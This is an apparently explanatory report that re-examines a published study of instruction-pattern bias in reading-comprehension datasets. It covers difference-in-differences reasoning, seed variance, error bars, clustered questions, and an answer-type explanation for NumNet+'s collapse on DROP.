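G(P) − G(N) = [F(P, P) − F(N, P)] + [F(N, N) − F(P, N)]

Each bracket compares two models on the same questions, and here each equals 6 points. In real data, nearly all of the total could come from one bracket, so it's best to report all four scores.

Economists use the same calculation, called difference-in-differences, to estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in a group it affected with the change in a group it didn't. The calculation assumes parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) defines this for the standard case as the assumption that the two groups' average outcomes would have moved in parallel without the policy. In the split test, the assumption is that if matching the wording had no effect, changing the training set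 would raise or lower the scores on P and N by the same number of points.

That can easily fail. Suppose the pattern-bearing training examples are simply better, perhaps because they contain fewer mistakes, and training on them halves a model's errors on every kind of question:

| Training set (invented scores) | Tested on P | Tested on N | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| N | 90 | 60 | 30 |

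G(P) − G(N) is now −15, although matching the wording has no effect. The harder questions gained more points because they had more errors to remove. The ratio of errors is the same in both rows, with models making four times as many errors on N as on P.

So the answer can depend on the scale. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that the parallel-trends assumption holds on every scale that keeps outcomes in the same order under essentially three conditions: the treatment is as good as random, the distribution of untreated outcomes stays the same over time, or the population divides into one group that meets the first condition and another that meets the second. Crowdworkers did not choose their wording at random, so the split test can't count on the first condition.

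It helps to check whether each model beats the other on the kind of question it was trained on. In the first example, each does, by 80 to 74 on P and 70 to 64 on N. Both brackets in the rearranged formula are then positive, and they stay positive on any scale that keeps the four scores in the same order. Changing to such a scale can change the size of the difference but not its sign. In the second example, pattern-only training gives the higher score on both parts, so something other than the match in wording may be responsible.

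### Making the training sets equal in size

A training set can be better just because it is bigger. Quoref has 11,052 training examples with the pattern and 8,347 without it, so a model trained on P sees 32% more data. In ClariQ, P is almost six times as large as N. These differences in size could produce results like those in the second table above even if wording had no effect.

The solution is to cut every training set down to the size of the smallest. For Quoref, this would mean:

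- **Pattern-free only:** all 8,347 examples.
- **Pattern-only:** 8,347 examples drawn at random from the 11,052.
- **Mixed:** 4,755 pattern-bearing and 3,592 pattern-free examples, which keeps the proportions of the full training set.

All three models should also train for the same number of steps with the same settings. The mixed set takes the place of full training in the formula for the benefit of adding pattern-free data, so the formula measures the effect of replacing some examples rather than adding more. Besides size, the sets need to be matched on other properties, such as the types of answers they contain.

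In their study of individual workers, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of one worker's test items into the training set. They first removed the same number of other training items at random, so extra data could not explain any gain in scores. On two of their three datasets, scores on that worker's remaining test items rose by 10 to 20 points.

Reif and Schwartz used a different control that is easier to add to an existing experiment. Alongside the model trained only on typical items, they trained one on a random subset of the same size. On MultiNLI's unusual test items, the results were:

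| Training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 71.9% |
| Random subset, same size as the typical items | 71.9% |
| Typical items only | 50.5% |

Removing a random fifth of the data made no difference, so the 21-point drop came from which items were missing. This control is less informative when the cut is large. A random subset of 1,280 ClariQ examples would be only 15% of the data, and both models might do badly.

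Matching leaves few training examples when the dataset is small. For ROPES, it would leave 366 in each training set, and the results of fine-tuning on so few could vary a lot. Researchers could draw a new random sample for each run, so that the variation between runs also reflects the choice of examples.

### Repeating the training

The random choices in fine-tuning depend on a starting number called the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning run, which trained a model to reason in Greek, with three different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the differences between training methods that they had been interpreting.

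The problem can be much worse on questions unlike the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the same inference dataset. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on its usual development set. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the correct answer is no. In the split test, F(P, N) may therefore vary far more between runs than F(P, P), and a single run could show almost any gap.

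At least one of the seven datasets, MultiRC, is known to be unstable in this way. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.2 across five seeds, which is a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs that each training set needs:

runs ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference researchers want to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes 5 runs, a 6.3-point difference takes 11, and a 3.2-point difference takes 40. These numbers are rough because three runs are too few to estimate σ well. To compare G(P) with G(N), researchers should compute the gap separately for every run and use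 the standard deviation of those gaps as σ. More runs don't reduce the uncertainty from a small test set, such as the 42 ROPES questions, because every run is tested on the same questions.

Repeating the fine-tuning also doesn't show how much results vary with the randomness of pre-training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained 278 small models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task using groups of cities from the same region, and tested it on groups that mixed regions. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had done almost equally well in pre-training. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, accuracy varied much less between runs of the same model for most of them. Real language models may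 behave differently, but several runs from one pre-trained model could agree closely and still be a poor guide to how another would do. Where researchers can't get versions of a model pre-trained with different seeds, they can at least repeat the test on several different models.

### What the published study trained on

Parmar and colleagues used pattern-only training, full training and a series of mixtures. Each mixture contains all the pattern-free training examples plus 0%, 20%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pattern-bearing ones. The 0% mixture is pattern-free training, so the study includes the comparison needed for G(N). For the mixtures, however, they plot only the gap between the two test scores, so readers can't check whether each model does better on its own kind of question.

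They didn't include mixtures that start from P and add a little of N, or training sets of equal size. On Quoref, their smallest mixture has 8,347 examples and their largest has 19,399. If the gap changes along the series, the cause could be the growing share of questions with the pattern or the growing size of the training set.

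## What the seven-dataset experiment found and how certain its numbers are

Parmar and colleagues ran the split test on seven of their 14 datasets because training models on all 14 would have taken a lot of computing. For six of the seven, they used base and large versions of both T5 and BART, two pre-trained language models from around 2020 that write their answers as text. For the seventh, DROP, they used NumNet+, a RoBERTa model with extra parts for numerical reasoning.

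T5-base has 220 million weights, NumNet+ has 355 million and T5-large has 770 million. These sizes were normal for a 2022 study but are tiny by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to current models.

The researchers trained each model on only the patterned examples and, separately, on the full training set. They ran each setup with three seeds and reported the average F1. The tables below give the scores for T5. They also include NumNet+, which is in the base columns because its size is closer to T5-base. P and N are again the two parts of the test set, and the gaps are calculated from the reported scores.

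**After pattern-only training**

| Dataset | Base, P | Base, N | Gap | Large, P | Large, N | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 30.5 | 27.4 | 3.1 | 30.3 | 26.3 | 4.0 |
| DROP (NumNet+) | 75.7 | 31.8 | 43.9 | – | – | – |
| MultiRC | 40.5 | 33.7 | 6.8 | 42.0 | 37.4 | 4.6 |
| PIQA | 20.7 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 21.8 | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| Quoref | 85.9 | 66.0 | 19.9 | 92.1 | 81.1 | 11.0 |
| ROPES | 57.0 | 42.0 | 15.0 | 57.8 | 58.2 | −0.4 |
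| SciQA | 80.7 | 79.7 | 1.0 | 82.8 | 81.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 55.9 | 42.2 | 13.7 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 4.5 |

**After full training**

| Dataset | Base, P | Base, N | Gap | Large, P | Large, N | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 30.5 | 26.9 | 3.6 | 30.7 | 26.9 | 3.8 |
| DROP (NumNet+) | 76.0 | 78.9 | −2.9 | – | – | – |
| MultiRC | 40.5 | 39.0 | 1.5 | 42.4 | 44.5 | −2.1 |
| PIQA | 20.7 | 19.8 | 0.9 | 21.9 | 20.6 | 1.3 |
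| Quoref | 86.7 | 73.1 | 13.6 | 92.1 | 81.1 | 11.0 |
| ROPES | 59.9 | 48.7 | 11.2 | 59.0 | 64.2 | −5.2 |
| SciQA | 80.6 | 80.2 | 0.4 | 82.8 | 82.9 | −0.1 |
| Average | 56.4 | 52.4 | 4.0 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 1.4 |

Parmar and colleagues conclude from the first table that models often fail to generalize beyond instruction patterns. Their claim of large gaps "across all experiments" is too strong, because the SciQA gaps are about one point and T5-large did slightly better on ROPES questions without the pattern.

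They conclude from the second table that instruction bias often makes models look better than they are. On Quoref, for example, the overall test score is the average of the scores on questions with and without the pattern, weighted by the number of each, so T5-base scores 0.6 × 86.7 + 0.4 × 73.1 ≈ 81.3. When graduate students wrote Quoref-style questions without seeing any examples, only 8% of their questions had the pattern. A test set with that share, and otherwise the same kinds of questions, would give 0.08 × 86.7 + 0.92 × 73.1 ≈ 74.2. On this rough estimate, the repeated opening adds 7 points to the model's score. On DROP the effect is reversed, because the fully trained model does better on the questions without the pattern.

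### What the pattern-free training data added

The two tables can be combined to show how much each score changed when the researchers added the pattern-free training examples:

| Dataset | Base, P | Base, N | Large, P | Large, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| DROP (NumNet+) | +0.3 | +47.1 | – | – |
| MultiRC | 0.0 | +5.3 | +0.4 | +7.1 |
| PIQA | 0.0 | +4.8 | +0.1 | +5.3 |
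| Quoref | +0.8 | +7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROPES | +2.9 | +6.7 | +1.2 | +6.0 |
| SciQA | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +1.0 |

Scores on examples with the pattern barely changed, except on ROPES. Full training uses more data than pattern-only training, but if the models had simply been short of data, adding more would probably have raised scores both on these examples and on those without the pattern (N). So the gains on N probably come mostly from the kind of example added.

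The gains differ so much between datasets that treating them as one result is misleading. After training only on patterned DROP questions, the model failed most of the pattern-free questions and scored 44 points lower on them than on patterned questions. When the training data covered the whole task, it scored higher on the pattern-free questions instead. The change is probably because all the patterned training questions in DROP ask for a number, while many of the others don't.

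On Quoref, seeing more than 8,000 pattern-free examples helped T5-base by 7.1 points, but a gap of 13.6 points remained, about two thirds of the original. A lack of such examples therefore can't be the whole explanation for the gap. On MultiRC and PIQA, most of the gap closed.

The gap on ClariQ was small to begin with, and adding pattern-free examples didn't reduce it. Only 1,280 were added, though, so more might have helped. On SciQA, a model trained only on questions with "What AUX" did almost as well on questions without it, even though the pattern appears in 84% of the training set. Evidently, a model doesn't necessarily depend on a pattern just because it is very common.

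### Relative drops and averages

The percentages in the paper are relative drops, meaning the gap divided by the score on P. For Quoref-base after pattern-only training, the drop is 19.9 / 85.9 = 23.2%. PIQA has a smaller gap, 5.7 points, but a larger relative drop, 27.5%, because its scores are low. The often-quoted 58% for DROP corresponds to a gap of 43.9 points.

Both measures are valid. The relative drop shows what share of a model's performance is lost, but a reader who takes 27.5% to mean 27.5 points will badly misjudge the result on PIQA.

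The average drops for base and large models aren't directly comparable, because the base average includes DROP and the large average doesn't. Parmar and colleagues report a relative drop of 24.5% for base models and 8.3% for large ones after pattern-only training, and conclude that large models are generally less sensitive to instruction bias. Without DROP, the base models average 52.6 on P and 44.0 on N, a drop of 16.3%, which is about twice the large models' drop rather than three times. After full training, leaving out DROP raises the base models' drop from 7.1% to 9.8%, because DROP's gap there was negative, compared with a drop of 2.6% for large models.

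Even the corrected comparison depends on two datasets, ROPES and Quoref. Across the six datasets that both sizes share, the pattern-only gaps add up to 51.5 points for base models and 26.6 for large ones. ROPES accounts for 15.4 points of that 24.9-point difference and Quoref for 8.9, leaving 0.6 for the other four datasets combined. The average gap in those four is about 4 points for both sizes, and the large model's gap is slightly bigger on ClariQ and PIQA. ROPES has only 42 pattern-bearing test questions, and there is reason to doubt the Quoref-large scores, as explained below.

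BART gives less support for the idea that size helps:

| Average relative drop | T5-base* | T5-large | BART-base | BART-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-only training | 24.5% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 22.2% |
| Full training | 7.1% | 2.6% | about 10.5% | about 10.5% |

*Includes NumNet+ on DROP.

Parmar and colleagues describe the T5 and BART results as similar, which is fair if it means only that both show a gap. After pattern-only training, BART's performance dropped by more than 20% on Quoref and PIQA in both sizes, and by up to 45.9% on MultiRC. But BART-large was only a little less affected than BART-base, and after full training there was no difference between them.

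One BART result seems to include a failed training run. On SciQA, BART-large scored 77.5 on P and 69.6 on N after pattern-only training, but only 52.2 and 50.8 after full training, which adds more examples to the same set. If two of the three full-training runs had scored 77.5 on P and the third had scored zero, the average would be 51.7, close to the reported 52.2. That is a guess, since the paper gives only averages, but such failures do happen. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traces large differences between seeds to optimization difficulties in which the gradients used to adjust the weights vanish. The problem occurred in three related models, including RoBERTa, and small training sets could not explain it.

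### What changed between versions of the paper

The DROP scores after pattern-only training changed a lot between the first version of the paper, from 2022, and the final one:

| Version | P | N | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.2 | 6.3 | 51.9 | 89% |
| Final | 75.7 | 31.8 | 43.9 | 58% |

The final version's description of the experiment doesn't mention the change. Both versions show a collapse on pattern-free questions, so the conclusion still holds. But the score on N differs by a factor of five between them, so the exact size of the collapse is unreliable.

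The other oddity is that T5-large has the same Quoref scores, 92.1 and 81.1, in both final tables, although one model was trained on 11,052 examples and the other on 19,399. In the first version, the two training sets gave different scores. Several other models have the same score on P in both tables, which is not very surprising because those scores hardly differ, but only T5-large on Quoref matches on both P and N. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, especially since the same data raised T5-base by 7 points on N.

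If it is an error, one of the two pairs of scores is wrong, and the tables don't show which. The zero benefit for Quoref-large is then meaningless. The average for fully trained large models may also be wrong, because their 2.6% drop comes entirely from Quoref. Without Quoref, they average 47.4 on P and 47.8 on N, which is slightly better on questions without the pattern.

### The graded mixtures

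The first version of the paper includes the experiment with graded mixtures, which added more and more pattern-bearing examples to the pattern-free ones. Parmar and colleagues found that the gap often grew as the pattern became more frequent. The final version omits the experiment but still states this finding in its introduction.

The training set also grew with every step. For two of the datasets, the sizes work out as follows:

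| Pattern-bearing examples added | ClariQ: total | ClariQ: share with pattern | Quoref: total | Quoref: share with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,280 | 0% | 8,347 | 0% |
| 20% | 2,737 | 53% | 10,557 | 21% |
| 50% | 4,923 | 74% | 13,873 | 40% |
| 75% | 6,745 | 81% | 16,636 | 50% |
| 100% | 8,566 | 85% | 19,399 | 57% |

ClariQ's training set more than doubles at the first step and ends at almost seven times its original size. The share of examples with the pattern jumps to 53% at the first step, then changes much more slowly. A graph with the five mixtures along the bottom would be hard to interpret, because the same step represents very different changes in different datasets.

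A growing gap also doesn't have to mean that the pattern did any harm. Suppose the score on P rises from 74 to 80 as the model trains on more questions of that kind, while the score on N stays at 70. The gap grows from 4 points to 10, yet neither score has fallen. A falling score on N would be more worrying, because the added examples would then be damaging something the model could already do, but the gap alone can't distinguish the two cases.

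### Error bars for the gaps

The paper reports no error bars, and calculating them depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Parmar and colleagues want to know how models handle questions with and without a pattern in general, so they need to estimate accuracy on the wider population.

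The standard error of an average over n independent questions is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by √n. The paper doesn't include the individual scores, but their average, p, limits how much they can vary. If each score s lies between 0 and 1, then s² is at most s, so the average of s² is at most p. The variance is the average of s² minus p², so it is at most p − p², or p(1 − p). It equals this maximum when every score is either 0 or 1, as when the average is a proportion of right answers.

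Treating F1 as a proportion therefore gives the widest error bar that the average allows. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same point about the technical report for the Llama 3 models, which used the formula for proportions even on F1 scores and so tended to overstate this part of the uncertainty. For a gap between p on P and q on N, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p)/n_P + q(1 − q)/n_N )

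where n_P and n_N are the numbers of test questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For ROPES-base after pattern-only training:

√( 0.57 × 0.43/42 + 0.42 × 0.58/161 ) ≈ 0.086

So the gap is 15 points plus or minus 17. For Quoref-base after full training, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the gap is 13.6 plus or minus 3.3. The same calculation for all the base models gives:

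| Dataset | Gap, pattern-only training | Gap, full training |
|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 3.1 ± 4.2 | 3.6 ± 4.2 |
| DROP (NumNet+) | 43.9 ± 1.9 | −2.9 ± 1.7 |
| MultiRC | 6.8 ± 6.2 | 1.5 ± 6.3 |
| PIQA | 5.7 ± 2.7 | 0.9 ± 2.8 |
| Quoref | 19.9 ± 3.5 | 13.6 ± 3.3 |
| ROPES | 15.0 ± 17 | 11.2 ± 17 |
| SciQA | 1.0 ± 6.9 | 0.4 ± 6.8 |

After pattern-only training, the gaps on DROP, Quoref and PIQA are well above their margins of error, and the gap on MultiRC is just above its margin. After full training, only Quoref has a clearly positive gap, so only one of the seven datasets firmly supports the claim that instruction patterns inflate the scores of normally trained base models. Answers on ClariQ and PIQA often seem to earn partial credit, so the true margins of error for those datasets are presumably narrower than the table shows, and ClariQ's gap may well be real too.

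The seven datasets are more convincing together than individually. All seven base gaps are positive after pattern-only training, which would happen once in 128 times if each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative. Chance is a poor explanation for the results as a whole, but the gaps could still arise because the pattern-free questions are harder.

The ROPES test was unlikely to be conclusive. Its standard error was 8.6 points, so the true gap would have to be about 24 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. T5-base's scores after pattern-only training, 57 and 42, are also close to guessing. Lin and colleagues designed most ROPES questions to have two sensible answers, such as "more" and "less", and described a model that scored 61.6 F1 as little better than a random choice between them. T5-base may hardly be reasoning about cause and effect, so the gap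 between its scores doesn't reveal much about how it does so.

With so few questions, the ± 17 may even be too narrow. An interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For a single accuracy on a small test set, the paper recommends other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and doesn't shrink to zero width when a model gets every question right.

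The benefit of adding pattern-free data is easier to measure than a gap, because both models answer the same questions. If a question is hard for one model, it's probably hard for the other as well, and some of that shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller gives the formula for this paired comparison:

√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions. For Quoref-base, the benefit of 7.1 points has a margin of ± 4.1 if r is 0, and ± 2.9 if r is 0.5, the value Miller uses in an example. The benefit for ROPES is still uncertain, at 6.7 ± 7.7 with r at 0.5. The margin on the gap can't be narrowed this way, because P and N contain different questions.

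### Questions about the same passage

All these margins assume the questions are independent, but reading-comprehension datasets usually have several questions about each passage. If a passage is confusing, a model may get all the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information about the model than ten questions about ten passages.

The usual way to express the loss is the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows:

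design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per passage, and ρ measures how similar the scores are within a passage, from 0 (no more similar than scores from different passages) to 1 (identical). The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If each Quoref paragraph contributed four questions to a part of the test set and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 1.9, and the margin of ± 3.3 would become ± 4.5, still much smaller than a gap of 13.6 points.

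The effect can be much larger. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on school problems made from templates. Problems from the same template differ only in details such as names and numbers. Across draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates.

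Miller calculated that the standard error of a real model's DROP score was 0.44 points assuming the 9,622 questions were independent, and 1.34 after accounting for the questions coming in 588 groups. If NumNet+'s margins also tripled, the pattern-only gap would still be very large, at 43.9 ± 5.7. But the gap after full training would be −2.9 ± 5.2, which would no longer be good evidence that the model does better on pattern-free questions.

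Tripling is probably too pessimistic for a gap. Many DROP passages presumably have questions in both P and N, and a confusing passage would lower both scores, leaving the gap between them less affected. A method called bootstrapping takes account of this automatically. It needs the score on every question, and it works like this:

1. Draw passages at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original. Put each one back after drawing it, so that some passages appear more than once and others not at all.
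2. Take all the questions that belong to the drawn passages, divide them into P and N, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this many times. Bowyer and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions in their own bootstraps.
4. Sort the resulting gaps and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% interval.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the formulas are good enough. Bootstrapping is more useful for the split test, because the same procedure gives an interval for a relative drop or for the difference between two gaps, without a new formula for each.

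But bootstrapping can't make up for a lack of data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, it did about as badly as the usual formula on small test sets. It also fails when the questions come from very few sources. When Qiu resampled whole templates for a test that had only 10, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time. For programming tasks from two software projects, the figure was 53%, and for tasks from one project it was zero, because there was nothing to resample.

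ROPES may have this problem because its test questions probably come from only two writers. If one writer's questions are harder for models and also use "Which" less often, that alone could produce a gap. No resampling method could estimate from two writers how much the gap would change with different ones.

### Variation between training runs

Error bars based on the test questions don't include the variation between training runs. Parmar and colleagues reduced the effect of this variation by averaging over three seeds, but they don't report how much the three results differed. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of three has a standard error of σ/√3, or about 0.58σ.

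This could change the result on MultiRC. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports that accuracy on that dataset had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between runs. If the gap varied as much, the average of three runs would have a standard error of 2.0 points from training alone. Combining this with the 3.2 points from the test questions gives √(2.0² + 3.2²) ≈ 3.8 points. T5-base's pattern-only gap on MultiRC would then be 6.8 ± 7.4 points, an interval that no longer excludes zero.

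The true variation could be even larger, because a model trained only on patterned examples faces unfamiliar questions, and the results of the 100 copies of BERT varied widely on such questions. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit the training data about equally well, so the data don't determine which one a given run reaches.

Larger models may also vary more from run to run. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a dataset of sentence pairs. The standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. The paper estimates that these figures would fall to 0.21 and 2.08 without the chance effects of using a particular test set. So the BERT-base runs were nearly equally good and differed mainly in which test examples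 they happened to get right, while some BERT-large runs really were better than others.

If T5-large's scores varied between runs as much as BERT-large's, an average of three runs would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is more than the benefit of pattern-free data for the large model on ClariQ or SciQA. Three new seeds could also easily reverse a difference between the base and large models such as the one on PIQA, where the pattern-only gap is 5.7 points for T5-base and 6.5 for T5-large.

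## Checking whether pattern-free questions are harder or of a different kind

Chance can't explain NumNet+'s 44-point gap on DROP after pattern-only training. A learned template could, but the pattern-free questions could also be harder or ask for a kind of answer missing from the training set. DROP is good for telling these explanations apart because several teams have broken down its scores by answer type.

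### DROP's pattern and its answer types

Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, describe how crowdworkers wrote 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of them summaries of American football games. An answer can be a number, a date, or one or more spans, which are pieces of text copied from the passage or the question. The development set, which has the same 9,536 questions as Parmar and colleagues' test set, divides up like this:

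| Answer type | Share | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 61.9% | 15,000 |
| One span | 31.7% | John Kasay |
| Several spans | 4.8% | Kavadarci, Negotino, Vatasha |
| Date | 1.6% | 3 March 1992 |

The dominant pattern covers 62.5% of these questions, almost exactly the share whose answer is a number. One reason is that the data collection rules let workers enter a number only if their question named a unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?" The five most common three-word patterns among the number questions all start with "How many".

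The match is suspiciously close for a pattern that should cover only field goals, years, yards, points and touchdowns. DROP also has plenty of questions about how many people, percent or age groups there were, and Dzendzik and colleagues found that 60.4% of its questions begin with "how many", "how much" or "how old". The string search therefore probably matched "how many" followed by almost anything. If so, 62.5% is less surprising, and P is nearly the set of questions with numerical answers.

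Questions with the pattern and questions with numeric answers are not identical sets. "What year did the Great Turkish War end?" has a number as its answer but lacks the pattern. *NumNet* quotes an odd question that has the pattern but not a numeric answer, "How many from the census is bigger: Germans or English?", whose answer is "Germans".

### How NumNet+ produces an answer

NumNet has a separate output component for each of four kinds of answer:

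- a span from the passage
- a span from the question
- a count from 0 to 9
- an arithmetic expression, which gives each number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero and adds up the result

A fifth component chooses among them. NumNet+ can also give several spans as an answer. *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?* (2022) points out that NumNet+ cannot answer yes or no. It would therefore fail yes-or-no questions however it was trained.

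The training data contain the right answer but not the component that should produce it. Training therefore increases the total probability of the right answer across all the components that could give it:

Pr(answer) = sum over types of Pr(type) × Pr(answer | type)

A component learns to produce an answer only from questions whose answer it can give. If the answer is 15,000 and that number isn't in the text, the span components learn nothing from that question about where to find answers.

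Hu, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning*, built a similar model and found that the answers to 56.4% of DROP's training questions appear as spans. About 38% of all answers are spans or dates rather than numbers. Subtracting these leaves 18% of all questions, or roughly 30% of the number questions, where a model could copy the number from the text.

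So pattern-only training does train the span components somewhat, but nearly always to select numbers, and almost no training question rewards the model for answering with a name. The arithmetic component can also produce the same number by assigning it a plus and every other number a zero, so training does little to push the model toward choosing a span.

Other DROP models also score poorly on answer types they can't produce. Dua and colleagues tested a version of BERT that could only copy a span from the passage, and left out the 45% of training questions it couldn't answer that way. It scored 70.1 F1 on single-span questions and 14.8 on questions with a number as the answer. This 55-point gap is larger than NumNet+'s, and it clearly comes from what the model could output. Hu and colleagues' baseline could not give several spans as an answer, and it never got a question that needed them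 exactly right. It scored 22.7 F1 on those questions, while their own model, which could give several spans, scored 62.8.

### Are DROP's pattern-free questions harder?

A first way to compare difficulty is to train a model on the whole dataset and score it on each kind of question. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Question Directed Graph Attention Network for Numerical Reasoning over Text*, report that fully trained NumNet+ scores 83.1 F1 on numbers, 86.8 on spans and 63.9 on dates. The average for spans and dates, weighted by how common each is, is about 86, so together they are slightly easier than numbers. Parmar and colleagues' fully trained model also scored about 3 points higher on the questions without the pattern.

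The small difference depends on the scoring, though. DROP's official score accepts any of several people's answers. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, accepted only the main worker's answer, and NumNet+'s scores in their paper work out to about 80 on numbers and 75 on everything else. People can word a phrase in more ways than a number, so accepting a second answer raises scores more on phrases.

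Five points in one direction or three in the other is nothing like 44. Difficulty can't be the main cause of the collapse.

Questions can also look easier than they are if a fully trained model has a shortcut for them. DROP's development set has about 1,000 comparison questions, such as which of two groups is larger, and they usually name both possible answers. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues paired these questions with unrelated passages, Dua and colleagues' model still gave at least 95% of the correct answers it had given with the right passages. NumNet+ kept only 16% to 28%, so this shortcut probably didn't raise its score on pattern-free questions very much.

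### What the collapse shows

NumNet+ did badly on questions that asked for a name, and the best explanation is that it had almost no training in giving that type of answer. The gap disappeared once the training data included such questions.

There is also reason to doubt that the model learned a template from the words "How many". Every question in pattern-only training contained those words, so they couldn't help the model tell one question from another. Always giving a number worked just as well as learning to give one when the question says "how many". The words can help a fully trained model distinguish between questions, but they may also mislead it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, NumNet+ was asked how many months passed between two events and answered 3 by counting, when it should have subtracted one month from the other to get 2. They suggest that the words "how many" led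 it to treat the question as a counting problem, though this is a single example.

The final score on N, 31.8, is a little too high for a model that can't give names or phrases. If it got all of those questions wrong and scored 76 on the number questions in N, as it did on P, number questions would have to make up 42% of N, or about 1,500 questions. But the test set has only about 5,900 number answers, so more than 1,500 of the "how many" questions in P would need non-number answers, which is hard to believe. The model must have gotten some names or phrases right, perhaps because a component trained to find the relevant number in a passage can sometimes find the relevant name. The score of 6.3 in the paper's first version is much more consistent with a completely untrained answer type.

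Researchers with access to the model could check the diagnosis in several ways:

- **Record which component it chooses.** If it almost never chooses a span on N, the wrong type of answer explains most of the errors.
- **Force it to use the span component on questions that need a span.** If the answers become good, the component works and the model was just failing to choose it. If they stay bad, the component itself lacks training.
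- **Add training questions from another dataset.** SQuAD's answers are spans, and its questions come from different instructions. If adding some of them raised the score on N, the cause would be the type of answer and not DROP's wording.
- **Use the narrow pattern as written.** Train on "how many yards", "how many points" and so on, then test on "how many people" and "how many percent". All the answers are numbers, so a gap would need another explanation.

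DROP models may still rely on shortcuts, and two other results are much better evidence of this than the collapse on N. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues shuffled all the words in each question, leading models still scored roughly 35 to 61 F1. Given only the first five words, most models kept about a third of their correct answers.

### Matching the two parts

Outside DROP, the difference in answer type is usually less extreme, and researchers can adjust for it. They label every test question with its answer type, compute the gap separately within each type, and average the results using the same weights for P and N:

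matched gap = sum over types of weight × [F1(P, type) − F1(N, type)]

The weights could be each type's share of the whole test set. In this invented example, the model does equally well on both parts once the number of answers is the same:

| Question asks for | Share of P | Share of N | F1 in either part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90% | 60% | 85 |
| Several answers | 10% | 40% | 65 |

The overall scores are 83 on P and 77 on N, a gap of 6 points, but the matched gap is zero.

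This could matter for Quoref, where a 13.6-point gap remained after full training. *How Many Answers Should I Give?* (2023) counts 220 questions with several answers among Quoref's 2,418 development questions. If all 220 were in N, they would make up 23% of it. On DROP, Hu and colleagues' model scored 20 points lower when the answer had several spans instead of one. If the same 20-point gap held on Quoref, these questions would account for about 4.5 of the 13.6 points. The true figure is probably lower, because questions with "What are the names of" fit the pattern if the search accepts "names", and so would not be in N.

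The two sets of questions also need to match in length, especially the length of their answers. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested a small model on SQuAD questions with misleading sentences added to the passages. The model gave exactly the right answer to 68% of "when" questions but only 32% of "why" questions, though there were only 34 "why" questions. A reason is usually longer than a date, so a model has more chances to get a word wrong.

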